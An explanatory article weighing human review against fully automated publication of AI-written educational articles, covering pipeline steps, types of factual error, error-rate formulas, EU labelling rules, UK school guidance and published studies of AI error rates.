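# Human review and full automation in AI-written educational articles

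## How is an AI-written article made, and where can a person check it?

An AI-written educational article is a factual text for learners that a language model has drafted. A language model is software that has been trained on a very large body of text and produces new text in response to an instruction. Simpler programs were generating articles long before this. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing on Wikipedia, reports that the site's first bot made articles from US census results, and that programs generated over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions.

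A bot that wrote articles from census data could only restate that data. A language model can look for sources, write about almost anything and test its own draft, so a publisher can now put out an article that no person has read. This is unreviewed publication, even if software has tested the text. Under human review, a person reads the text before publication and can change or stop it. Whether this review is necessary depends on how often the software makes mistakes and whether other steps in production would catch them, so it helps to follow one article from start to finish.

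### One article, step by step

Suppose a publisher wants an article on volcanoes for twelve-year-olds and makes it by a process close to that of a working system. In *An AI Factory for Technology Education*, Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini (2026) describe their own pipeline, which produces guides to AI tools for adult readers. In five months it published 26 guides and took about 1.5 hours of its operator's time per week, or a little over an hour per guide. The operator steps in only to pick the topic, approve the outline and approve the finished text.

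The work starts with sources, and checking them is the best use of a person's time because one bad page can put ten false claims into the draft, and removing the page removes them all. Hernandez and colleagues use videos and forum threads only to find out what people want to know and how they talk about it, but every factual claim must trace back to official documentation. For the volcano article, the publisher could collect pupils' questions from anywhere but take the answers from a geological survey. The software also stops when its scan of sources finds almost nothing. They cite an earlier run in which a fallback search missed a relevant topic and the resulting briefing still looked authoritative.

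The next step is an outline, which a person can reorder or extend before any text exists. An editor who wants a paragraph on ash clouds should ask for it at this stage. The model then writes the draft, which consists largely of claims. A claim is one statement that somebody can check as true or false, such as "Krakatoa erupted in 1883". *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents an article generator that links every sentence to the extracts from web documents behind it. With these links, an editor can check a claim by opening one extract instead of researching it afresh.

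After the draft is written, software, usually a language model, checks its claims before publication. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) show the common method in *LLMpedia*, though they used it to audit finished articles. They had models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. A model then split articles into single claims, software fetched evidence using only the subject's name (so that the article could not steer the search), and a model labelled each claim as supported, refuted or, if the evidence did not settle it, insufficient. A person can set the rules for such a check and decide on the claims it flags. The check in the pipeline of Hernandez and colleagues is weaker because the agent that wrote the guide reviews its own work against checklists and no second model reads it. The pipeline therefore relies heavily on the operator's final approval.

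Kumoi, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models*, kept full records of a teacher's review of two narrated lessons, which 245 pupils at a Japanese high school then watched. The teacher issued twelve revision instructions over five rounds and made further edits by hand. Some changes were minor, such as cutting a pair discussion that made no sense in a video. Another fixed a serious contradiction in an example about where to buy a drink, though each sentence read well on its own. The model wrote that all four shops were within a ten-minute walk, listed one of them at fifteen minutes, and then ruled that shop out for being too far. The teacher was one of the researchers, and nobody audited the lessons independently, so any errors the review missed are not in the records.

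Since 2 August 2026, European law has required publishers to tell readers when AI-generated text on a matter of public interest has appeared without human review or editorial control, according to the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. In the full text of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) counts as human review only a deliberate examination by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, automated review and a cursory sign-off do not qualify. A non-expert editor, meaning a competent reader and editor without training in the article's subject, can read the volcano article and stop it, but her review would probably not meet that definition. A publisher can also qualify through an editor-in-chief who controls the substance of the text, including its facts. The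 rule requires a label but does not ban unreviewed articles. It covers matters that merit public debate, so a children's page on how lava forms may well fall outside it, while a page on climate change probably would not.

An article can still change at publication, after a person has approved it. If software shortens the approved text for phone screens, nobody has reviewed the version that pupils read. Under the Commission's guidelines, a substantive AI change at this point also voids the exemption from labelling. A person can prevent this by freezing the approved text and reading any new version.

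An escaped error is one that is still in the text when readers see it, and only a correction can remove it. A person can answer complaints, fix the page and keep a log of corrections. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023, and found 121 errors in words, 79 in numbers and 30 in whole phrases. A publisher can use a log like this to decide what to check more carefully. But the log contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and twelve-year-olds learning about volcanoes rarely know enough to notice any.

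### Five kinds of error

The plainest kind is the false fact: "Krakatoa erupted in 1838." The year was 1883.

Now suppose the article states that people heard Krakatoa nearly 5,000 kilometres away, and cites a page about tsunamis that never mentions the sound. The statement is true. It is still an unsupported claim, one that its cited source does not contain, and an editor has to count it separately from a false one. Saeed and Razniewski's audit shows how much hangs on this. For one model's articles, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence refuted 1.2% of claims and left 30.5% unsettled. Add the two figures together and the articles look hopeless; drop the larger one and they look nearly perfect. (These articles cited nothing, so "unsettled" refers to the evidence that the software fetched.)

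A check that compares a draft with its sources can miss outdated facts, because the sources may be outdated too. "Mauna Loa last erupted in 1984" was true until November 2022, and older pages still contain the sentence. Some checks let outdated facts through by design. *AutoData* (2026), a system for choosing texts to train language models on, instructs its checking model not to list outdated statements unless they are clearly wrong today. That is sensible for sorting training data, but a publisher who used the same instruction could end up teaching children outdated science.

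Most volcanoes form where two plates meet, but Hawaii's stand in the middle of a plate, so "Volcanoes form where two plates meet" is a misleading simplification. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) calls this error overgeneralization. In one of its examples, the source reports that aspirin lowered the risk of heart attack in patients over 50 but had no effect on younger people, and the simplified version reports only the lower risk.

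The last kind of error is omission, which can leave a child with a dangerous misunderstanding even when every sentence is true. The article explains that lava usually flows slowly enough for people to walk away from it, but leaves out pyroclastic flows, which are clouds of hot gas and ash that move too fast for anyone to outrun.

Omission and oversimplification are also the errors people agree on least. Vendeville and colleagues had annotators label simplified sentences from scientific abstracts, and lost content was the most frequent error, at about a fifth of the labelled items. But when five annotators labelled the same 104 items, all five agreed on only a quarter of them about whether there was a simplification error, so any count of these errors depends heavily on who does the labelling.

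The standard measure, the claim error rate, is the share of claims in a text that are false, including outdated facts and simplifications that are untrue as written. The measure is limited because it does not count omissions, which leave no claim on the page to mark wrong.

### Two formulas

Readers meet whole articles, so a publisher also needs the article error rate, the share of articles that contain at least one false claim. Call the claim error rate p and the number of claims in an article n. Any one claim is true with probability 1 − p. If errors fall independently of one another, all n claims are true with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the rest of the articles contain an error:

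Article error rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 0.5% and n = 150, then 0.995^150 is about 0.47, so 53% of articles contain an error even though the writer gets 199 out of 200 claims right. These inputs, like all those below, are invented to illustrate the calculation and don't describe a real system. To bring the flawed share down to 5% at the same length, the writer could make only about one false claim in 2,900.

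The assumption that errors are independent is weak, because one bad source or misunderstood idea often spoils several sentences. Suppose the 150 claims form 30 groups of five, and each group is wholly right or wholly wrong. The claim error rate is still 0.5%, but the article error rate is now 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%. Fewer articles contain errors, but those that do have at least five false claims each. If instead no article had more than one false claim, the article error rate would rise to 75%. A publisher therefore can't work out the article error rate from the claim error rate alone, and has to count the articles that contain errors.

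The other formula follows errors through the checks. An article starts with n·p false claims on average. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a check or a reviewer finds, and a publisher can measure it with planted errors, known mistakes that somebody has inserted into a text for the purpose. If the automated check has catch rate a, it leaves a share 1 − a. If the reviewer has catch rate h, she leaves a share 1 − h of those:

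Escaped errors per article = n·p·(1 − a)(1 − h)

With n = 150 and p = 2%, the draft contains three errors on average. A check with a = 0.7 reduces that to 0.9, and a reviewer with h = 0.5 reduces it to 0.45. By the article formula, about 36% of articles still contain at least one false claim. The calculation applies only if whoever finds an error fixes it and adds no new one.

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the reviewer catches the errors the check missed as often as she catches errors in general. In *Probabilities in Proofreading*, Polya (1976) used the same multiplication to estimate how many misprints two people reading the same proofs had both missed, and called the readers' independence "an essential assumption". If one reader finds 20 misprints and the other 15, with 10 in common, his method gives an estimate of (20 − 10)(15 − 10)/10 = 5 misprints that neither found.

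But some errors are harder for everyone to see. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that a model with one fixed catch rate can mislead badly when misprints differ in this way. According to *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a page on the Distributed Proofreaders wiki, Polya's estimate then comes out too low. In the volcano example, the same two catch rates could let through anywhere from 0 to 0.9 errors. If the check catches every easy error and no hard ones, and the reviewer also catches only easy ones, she finds nothing new and 0.9 errors escape, twice the calculated number. If she instead catches exactly the errors that the check misses, none escape.

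The pessimistic end deserves more weight when both checks are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to err together, and more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These were multiple-choice questions on law, where many models can choose the same tempting wrong option, so the exact figure will not carry over to articles. Still, running the same check twice does not justify multiplying 0.3 by 0.3, because the two runs are likely to miss many of the same errors.

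A human reviewer can also lose her independence. If she sees that the check has passed a claim and accepts the verdict even though it is wrong (over-reliance), she catches fewer of the errors that only she could have stopped.

### Four arrangements

A publisher can place people around the pipeline in four main ways. The table uses the invented numbers above: three errors in the draft, a check that catches 70% of them, and a reviewer who catches half of the rest.

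| Arrangement | What a person reads before publication | Escaped errors per article |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every article | Everything | 0.45 |
| A person reviews routed articles | The fifth of articles with the lowest confidence scores | 0.63 |
| A person audits a sample after publication | Nothing | 0.90, until corrections |
| Nobody looks | Nothing | 0.90 |

*Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes the review of every article made with Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy in the UK. Software moderates the content, and the teacher who plans the lesson is the human check.

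Routing means sending some items to a person and letting the others pass, by a stated rule such as the machine's confidence. The 0.63 in the table is based on the assumption that the 20% of articles sent to a reviewer contain 60% of the remaining errors, so the reviewer provides 60% of the benefit for 20% of the reading. If the confidence scores carried no information, the same effort would leave 0.81. Routing works better when errors are concentrated in fewer articles, because there are fewer bad articles to find. *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation* (2026) uses this type of rule for chat replies to pupils. Automated checks handle the ordinary messages, and a pupil's message that discloses a risk triggers an alert to the educator.

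A sample audit done after publication does not protect the first readers, but the publisher can learn from it how bad the output is and repair or withdraw a whole batch. Auditors can also check a sample before publication. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), a panel of models filtered exercises, and eight experienced teachers then rated 446 that had passed. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion to Saeed and Razniewski's work, samples because checking every claim in a million articles would cost too much. In its public audit, a model checked 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects.

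Articles can also be published without a person checking each one. *Machines in the Margins* mentions a single user who automatically generated over a million articles, of disputed quality, for the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, which is more than one person could have read.

A publisher's actual review process may also differ from the one it specifies. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) specifies automated detection, expert review and audit records for its AI-drafted courses. The automated detection ran and produced six reports, some of them unfavorable. The paper describes the expert sign-off as fully specified but "not yet fully evidenced in execution records".

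## Why remove human review, and why keep it?

A publisher can require an expert's sign-off and never fully carry it out, and one obvious reason is cost. If a batch has 10,000 articles with 150 claims each, and a reviewer needs four minutes to find the evidence for a claim and compare the two, the review takes 100,000 hours, or about 57 years of work for one person. At £20 an hour, that costs £2 million, or £200 per article. These inputs are assumptions, but review would still be expensive if they changed considerably. Even if every sentence linked to the passage behind it and each check took thirty seconds, the batch would take one person about seven years.

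When a publisher reports that a person approves everything, that person often hasn't checked each claim. At four minutes a claim, Hernandez and colleagues' operator could check fewer than twenty claims in the time they spend on a whole guide.

### The case for removing review

Cost alone shows only that review is expensive. The full argument for dropping it runs like this:

1. Checking every claim in a large collection costs more than the publisher can pay. (Empirical)
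2. The lighter review that it can pay for catches few errors that software has not already caught. (Empirical)
3. Waiting for a reviewer keeps outdated statements online for longer. (Empirical)
4. For many subjects and languages, the alternative to an unreviewed article is no article. (Empirical)
5. Learners gain more from the true claims in such an article than they lose from the false ones. (Partly empirical, but how to weigh a gain against a harm is a value judgement)

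Conclusion: the publisher should publish without human review.

One reason for the low opinion of light review is the suspicion that reviewers approve almost anything. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because if 95 articles in 100 are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 95. Only planted errors can show whether a reviewer is reading. The Japanese teacher who gave twelve revision instructions on two lessons was certainly reading, but a researcher with two lessons probably has more patience than an employee with two hundred. If reviewers do approve texts without checking them, a publisher could give them fewer texts.

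The other source is the claim that machines already check facts better than typical people do. Even if they do, a reviewer is still useful if she catches some of what the software misses. She doesn't have to be better overall. In the invented example of the three-error draft, the reviewer has the lower catch rate and still halves the number of escaped errors, provided she doesn't fail on the same ones as the software. There is some reason to hope that she won't. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of AI systems "jagged": in February, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Newer models may have closed those particular gaps. But as long as software is weak in places where people aren't, an ordinary reader can be worth having,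 since she needs no training to notice, for example, that a fifteen-minute walk takes longer than ten minutes.

Speed is a weaker reason to remove human review than it seems, because an update usually changes only a few claims. When a volcano erupts, a pipeline can update every page that mentions it within the hour, while a reviewer with a backlog might take a month. But if each of the 10,000 articles needs three new claims a year, a reviewer can check them all in 2,000 hours, a little over one person's working year. This requires software that edits only the affected claims. If a model rewrites a whole article to change one date, the reviewer has to check all 150 claims again.

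The best argument for removing human review is that some articles would otherwise be missing. A fourteen-year-old may want to read about soil erosion in a language with two million speakers, but nobody will spend £200 on reviewing that article, let alone pay someone to write it. Bots have already created most of the articles in some editions of Wikipedia.

Still, without an unreviewed article, readers are less likely than they once were to be left with nothing. A pupil with a phone can ask a chatbot or put an English page through a translator, so an unreviewed article has to be better than those. It often will be, because everyone reads the same page and one correction fixes it for all later readers, whereas a chatbot's private answer stays wrong. A more serious worry is that languages without writers also tend to lack sources and readers who would report mistakes. Models have also had less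 text to learn from in these languages, so the error rate is probably highest where the case for unreviewed articles is strongest.

The argument also answers only one of the publisher's two questions. Let b be the benefit of an article to one reader, d the harm that one escaped error does to a reader, and e the number of errors that escape without review. Let N be the number of readers, h the reviewer's catch rate and r the cost of reviewing the article. Then:

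Publishing is better than having no article when b > e·d

Adding a reviewer is worth the money when N·h·e·d > r

The number of readers matters only in the second formula. With e = 0.9, h = 0.5 and r = £200, review removes 0.45 errors per article, so each error removed costs about £444. If 50 people read the page, review costs roughly £9 for each reader spared an error. If 50,000 people read it, the cost is less than a penny. Nobody can put a precise value on d in pounds, but the comparison between the two pages doesn't depend on it. A publisher can reasonably skip review for the article on soil erosion but should still have someone review the popular page on volcanoes, even though the same pipeline wrote both. If an error could injure someone, d is so large that review is worth the expense even for fifty readers.

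### The case for keeping it

1. A pipeline repeats one mistake in every article that the faulty part touches. (Empirical)
2. Automated checks miss many of these mistakes, because models tend to err together. (Empirical)
3. Children cannot catch what the checks miss. (Empirical)
4. Whoever teaches children through a text must be able to answer for it. (Value judgement)
5. Nobody can answer for a text that no person has read. (Value judgement)

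Conclusion: a person should read every article before publication.

A habitual mistake affects more articles when one pipeline writes them all. Suppose a hundred writers produce a hundred articles each, and one of them habitually confuses feet with metres. If 4% of articles contain a height in feet, that writer gets four articles wrong. A pipeline with the same fault that wrote all 10,000 articles would get 400 wrong. The checking model may also miss the errors if its evidence comes from the same faulty conversion step.

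This difference between people and pipelines is real, but it justifies less reading than the conclusion calls for. A fault in 400 articles out of 10,000 is easy to find. A reviewer who reads 74 at random has a 95% chance of finding it, assuming she recognises it when she sees it. An engineer can then repair the step and regenerate the affected pages, which is easier than retraining a writer. Full review is hard to replace when faults are rare. If only ten articles share a fault, the reviewer has to read about 2,600 for the same chance of finding it.

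When adults read about an unfamiliar subject, they usually know enough to find some mistakes odd and know where else to look, but twelve-year-olds usually don't.

### Who answers for the text?

Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises, because more data will not settle them. If an article teaches a child something false, it seems wrong for the publisher to blame the software, and having a named reviewer looks like the remedy.

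*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best reason to distrust that remedy. Elish defines a moral crumple zone as a situation in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system's behaviour. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person in an automated system can end up absorbing blame, which protects the machine and its owners.

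One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly displayed the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but others had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

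A publisher might put two full-time reviewers in charge of 10,000 articles a year. They would have about 21 minutes for each article, or eight seconds per claim, and no say in the model, the sources or the pace. If a parent complained about a dangerous sentence, the publisher could name the reviewer who approved it and leave the pipeline unchanged. A reviewer in this position may be worse than none, because readers and managers believe that somebody has checked the text.

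This defeats the argument from responsibility only if that argument assumes that naming a reviewer is enough. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for an article only if she had time to check it, could see the evidence and was free to stop its publication. Otherwise, the people who set her workload should be held responsible for the result.

It also weakens the premise that nobody can answer for an unread text. A cannery answers for tins that nobody has opened, because it tests samples from each batch and knows how often they fail. A publisher could answer for unread articles on similar grounds, but articles vary much more than tins in a batch, so fifty good pages on volcanoes are little evidence that the page on vaccines is good. Every article needs a publisher who will accept the blame for errors and pay to correct them, but whether someone must also read it before publication depends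 on what the errors are.

### What European law attaches to review

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, the rule on labelling unreviewed AI text, also separates review from responsibility. To avoid the label, a text must have had human review or editorial control, and a person or company must also hold editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's guidelines, this means the ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them. A company can hold it, so the law does not require an individual reviewer to take the blame.

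The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, postponed some of the Act's deadlines but not the one for this rule (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a 2026 summary by the law firm Cobalt). The Commission describes one exception, which gives makers of existing AI systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Publishers get no such delay. An article that a model wrote in July needs a label if it was published on or after 2 August, but not if it was published earlier. Publishers outside the EU must also comply if they aim their articles at readers there. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two is the limit.

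Whether an educational article falls under the rule depends mostly on its audience and topic. The text must be open to a fairly large number of unrelated readers, whether or not they pay. A free children's encyclopedia clearly is, while a worksheet for one class probably isn't. The Commission also places outside the rule a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. By the same logic, an app that writes a new article for each pupil would escape this particular duty, although a person is least likely to review text of that kind. (Users may still have to learn that they are dealing with an AI system, under a different part of Article 50.)

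The topics the Commission lists include politics, fundamental rights, public health, environmental protection and any scientific development that may be a subject of public debate. A page on vaccination or elections would therefore need either a label or a proper review, while a page on long division almost certainly would not. None of the Commission's examples for this rule is a school text. The closest are an unreviewed, self-published book on climate change and a lifestyle article on diets for a particular disease. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases authoritatively. A children's publisher with a mixed catalogue might find it simplest to label everything. The Commission expects labels to use words that children understand when children are part of the audience.

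Publishers who want to show that their review is real can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission's page for the code. Media companies that work under editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must write a review policy that names who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures behind the review. They do not have to document the review of any individual text.

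Without a record for each article, an outsider can hardly tell a careful approval from a cursory one, so a reviewer can be one in name only. The description of staff helps a little, because a regulator who sees two reviewers for 10,000 articles can calculate that they had eight seconds per claim.

The law requires little of publishers that drop review. They have to add a mark with the letters "AI", which the drafters of the code say is not meant to inform readers about trustworthiness. Competent review removes the need for the label even if the reviewer misses a false claim, so an article without errors may need the label just because nobody reviewed it.

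### What English schools require

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, contain no standard for factual accuracy and no maximum error rate for AI products in English schools. They cover harmful content, security, privacy, emotional dependence and pupils' habit of relying on the software instead of thinking for themselves. The provisions closest to an accuracy standard are that a product should "consistently perform as intended", that it should not mislead users or display unjustified confidence, and that suppliers need robust evidence for their claims about it. Suppliers must also run a formal complaints procedure for safety problems. The standards concern products that generate text, so they may not apply to a website of finished articles.

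The duty to check facts falls on teachers instead. According to the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2025), teachers who use AI must check that its output is accurate, and final responsibility always rests with them and their school or college. This is reasonable for one lesson plan in a teacher's own subject, but less so for a science teacher covering a history lesson with material from a supplier who has promised no particular accuracy. The October 2023 version of the department's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* had already warned that people can sense-check AI output only if they have some knowledge to compare it with. A supplier who knows its product's error rate and a teacher who doesn't, but who must answer for the errors, are in much the same position as Elish's designers and operators.

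### Two positions in between

Some publishers and editors reject both conclusions. One compromise is routing, in which a rule decides which articles a person checks. If the rule sends a fifth of the batch to a person, the 57 years of checking would fall to about eleven. The rule could use the software's confidence and, given the arguments above, how many people will read the page and how much harm an error could do.

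Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a working example of human review guided by automated detection. The non-profit trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, and runs their contributions through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. A person looks more closely at any text it flags, because such text is likely to contain claims that its cited sources do not support. Staff remove flagged text from live articles, and it stays out unless the contributor confirms every claim by quoting the source passage that supports it. In an end-of-term survey, 87% of the instructors who had received alerts found them somewhat or very useful.

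A publisher of AI-written articles can copy Wiki Education's burden of proof, under which a flagged claim stays out until someone produces the passage that supports it, but not its AI detector, which would flag everything. Wiki Education also admits that it has no good way to assess how much AI text the detector misses. Every rule for routing articles to human review has this weakness, because no reviewer reads the articles it lets through. Their errors go unnoticed unless the publisher also checks a random sample.

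The other compromise is to let AI help with research and feedback but not with drafting. Wiki Education recommends this to its contributors, and English Wikipedia banned the addition of chatbot text in March 2026. Contributors may ask a chatbot to suggest sources and topics to cover or to comment on a draft, but they write the sentences themselves. When a chatbot writes an encyclopedic sentence with a citation, the cited page frequently does not contain the claim. A writer who has to open the source to write the sentence is more likely to notice that the claim is missing.

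The detector flagged the largest share of students' contributions in spring 2025. That share has fallen to just above 10% since Wiki Education began its guidance and alerts that autumn, though some of the fall may come from students learning to disguise AI text, which the detector would miss. For a publisher, the larger drawback is that a person has to write every article. The method therefore saves little of the cost that made unreviewed publication attractive, and it doesn't fill gaps in coverage, such as a missing article on soil erosion in a small language.

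## How often are AI-written educational texts wrong?

Paying a person to write or review every article makes sense only if AI would otherwise make enough mistakes. Published error rates differ by a factor of several hundred. Tutors who supervised an AI maths tutor found factual errors in 0.1% of its messages. In a test of research reports, some leading models wrote reports in which more than half of the sentences were not supported by the pages they cited.

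Most of this difference comes from what the researchers counted. Some counted messages or exercises and others counted summaries or citations, any of which can contain a dozen claims or none. The researchers also disagreed about whether unsupported claims count as errors, since many of them are true. A rough guess from the evidence is that about one claim in a hundred is false in a sourced article on a well-covered subject, but none of the studies below measured this in articles for children.

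### Tutoring, exercises and exam feedback

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the learning platform Eedi, reports the lowest error rate. In a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools, LearnLM, a language model that Google trained for teaching, drafted 3,617 chat messages to pupils who had got a maths question wrong. Seventeen human tutors approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it, and they sent 74.4% unchanged. After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found five factual errors, equal to 0.5% of those drafts and 0.1% of all drafts.

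The 0.1% figure counts the 2,691 drafts sent unchanged as free of errors. A tutor had read each one, but tutors can miss errors in a live chat, and the later review covered only the changed drafts. If the unchanged drafts had the same error rate as the changed ones, there would be about 20 errors in total, or one in 185 messages, which would still be very good.

But the task made factual errors easy to avoid. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it and instructions to guide the pupil with questions. A message like "How did you get that answer?" contains no claim that could be false. The tutors mostly edited drafts for reasons other than accuracy, with 44% of the edits adjusting the pace of the conversation and 20% the tone. The paper gives no error count for the tutors who worked without LearnLM, so the trial doesn't show whether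 the software made fewer factual errors than they did.

Exercises have more room for error because they need both a sound question and a correct answer. The exercises in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* come from an app made by Campus AI, the company that published the study. The app uses a panel of models to check the exercises it generates, and about 36% are rejected. Teachers of Advanced Placement courses (university-level courses in US high schools) rated 446 of the remaining exercises and marked 2.2%, or about ten, as factually incorrect. With so few errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%.

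The teachers also found that 3.6% of the exercises had more than one valid answer. Campus AI counts these separately, but a pupil who picks a valid answer that the app doesn't accept will still be marked wrong. Together, the two groups make up nearly 6% of the exercises. It is also unclear how much the panel helped, because the paper does not report how many of the rejected exercises were actually wrong.

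*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) studied a task closer to writing an article, because the model had to explain things. Seventy students in Munich took a mock statistics exam, and GPT-4 commented on their answers. At least one error appeared in 167 of the 2,389 comments (7%), even though the instructors had supplied the correct solution to every task. One researcher read all the comments and flagged anything that might mislead a first-semester student, and a colleague checked the flagged comments.

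Two of the 38 tasks produced 64 of the 167 faulty comments. In one, the exam had introduced a new table and the model kept using the old one. In the other, a variable recorded whether a household had children, and the model treated it as the number of children. Thirteen tasks produced no errors. Errors that share a cause also cluster in articles.

About 11% of comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of comments on right answers, so the students who most needed help got the least accurate comments. Explaining a wrong answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake than confirming a right one, and a student who answered wrongly is less likely to notice the mistake. The same problem should affect articles, since people usually read them to learn about things they don't yet understand.

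The study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and a current model would probably mix up the two tables less often. But the study shows that a model can be given the right answer and still explain it wrongly. A publisher therefore needs good sources, but they don't guarantee a good article.

### Texts that cite sources

Longer texts with citations look much worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models that researched questions on the web and wrote reports with links to their sources. Software opened each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and supported the sentence citing it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences that cited them.

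An editor who checks a few links and sees that the pages exist and are on topic would approve nearly all of these citations. To verify a citation, she has to find the claim on the page, which takes longer.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 77%, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had 54%, so a newer model was not always better. Citations also got worse when the models did more research. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls (single actions such as a web search), the sources supported 79% of its sentences. With up to 150 calls, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. They tested only two models this way, but a publisher can easily act on the result by, for example, building an article on volcanoes from five good pages instead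 of a hundred.

A sentence failed if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judging model was uncertain, so these figures do not mean that 23% to 61% of the sentences were false. The software also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it. If the model that wrote the text meant the citation only for the last sentence, the earlier ones could wrongly fail.

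*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports a far lower failure rate, partly because it uses a different scale. Three models that anyone can download answered unsolved questions in biomedicine and cited research papers. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations led to no paper. A judging model read the titles and abstracts of the papers behind 4,649 real citations and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. If partial support counted as failure, the failure rate would be about 63% instead of 16%, close to the worst result for a leading model in *Cited but Not Verified*.

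The measured error rate also depends on who judges the claims. The share of unsupported claims was 10.6% with a second judging model, and people without medical training who checked a small sample flagged fewer than the models did. No medical expert has checked the results. The rates also varied between the models tested, from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 to 56.7% for GLM-5.1, although the GLM-5.1 figure comes from only 97 citations.

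Some of the unsupported claims are true. In one of Jeong's examples, a model wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. This is roughly correct, but the paper it cited was an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. An editor would have to spend time on the sentence even though it would not mislead a child.

Broken links are a smaller problem, and software can fix most of them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links produced by ten models and found that 5% to 18% did not open. They looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and estimated that 3% to 13% of all the links had never existed. This estimate is approximate because a real page that the archive never saved would look invented. In answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5,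 4% of links on mathematics failed, compared with 17% on healthcare and medicine. When Rao and colleagues let three models test their own links and replace the bad ones, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. These tests only check that a page opens, so the page may still not contain the claim.

### What current models know, and what they add

A model that writes without sources depends on what it learned in training. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this knowledge with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models cannot search for the answer and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

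The test's best-known result is its hallucination rate:

Hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The formula leaves out correct answers, so the result is not a claim error rate. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 1% of its answers are wrong. A model that knows almost nothing can have a rate near zero if it refuses to answer. In September 2026, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the test, 1%.

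The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), also gives each model's accuracy and a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong, which puts its hallucination rate at about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon looks like the safer choice for unreviewed articles, since a gap in an article usually does less harm than an invented fact.

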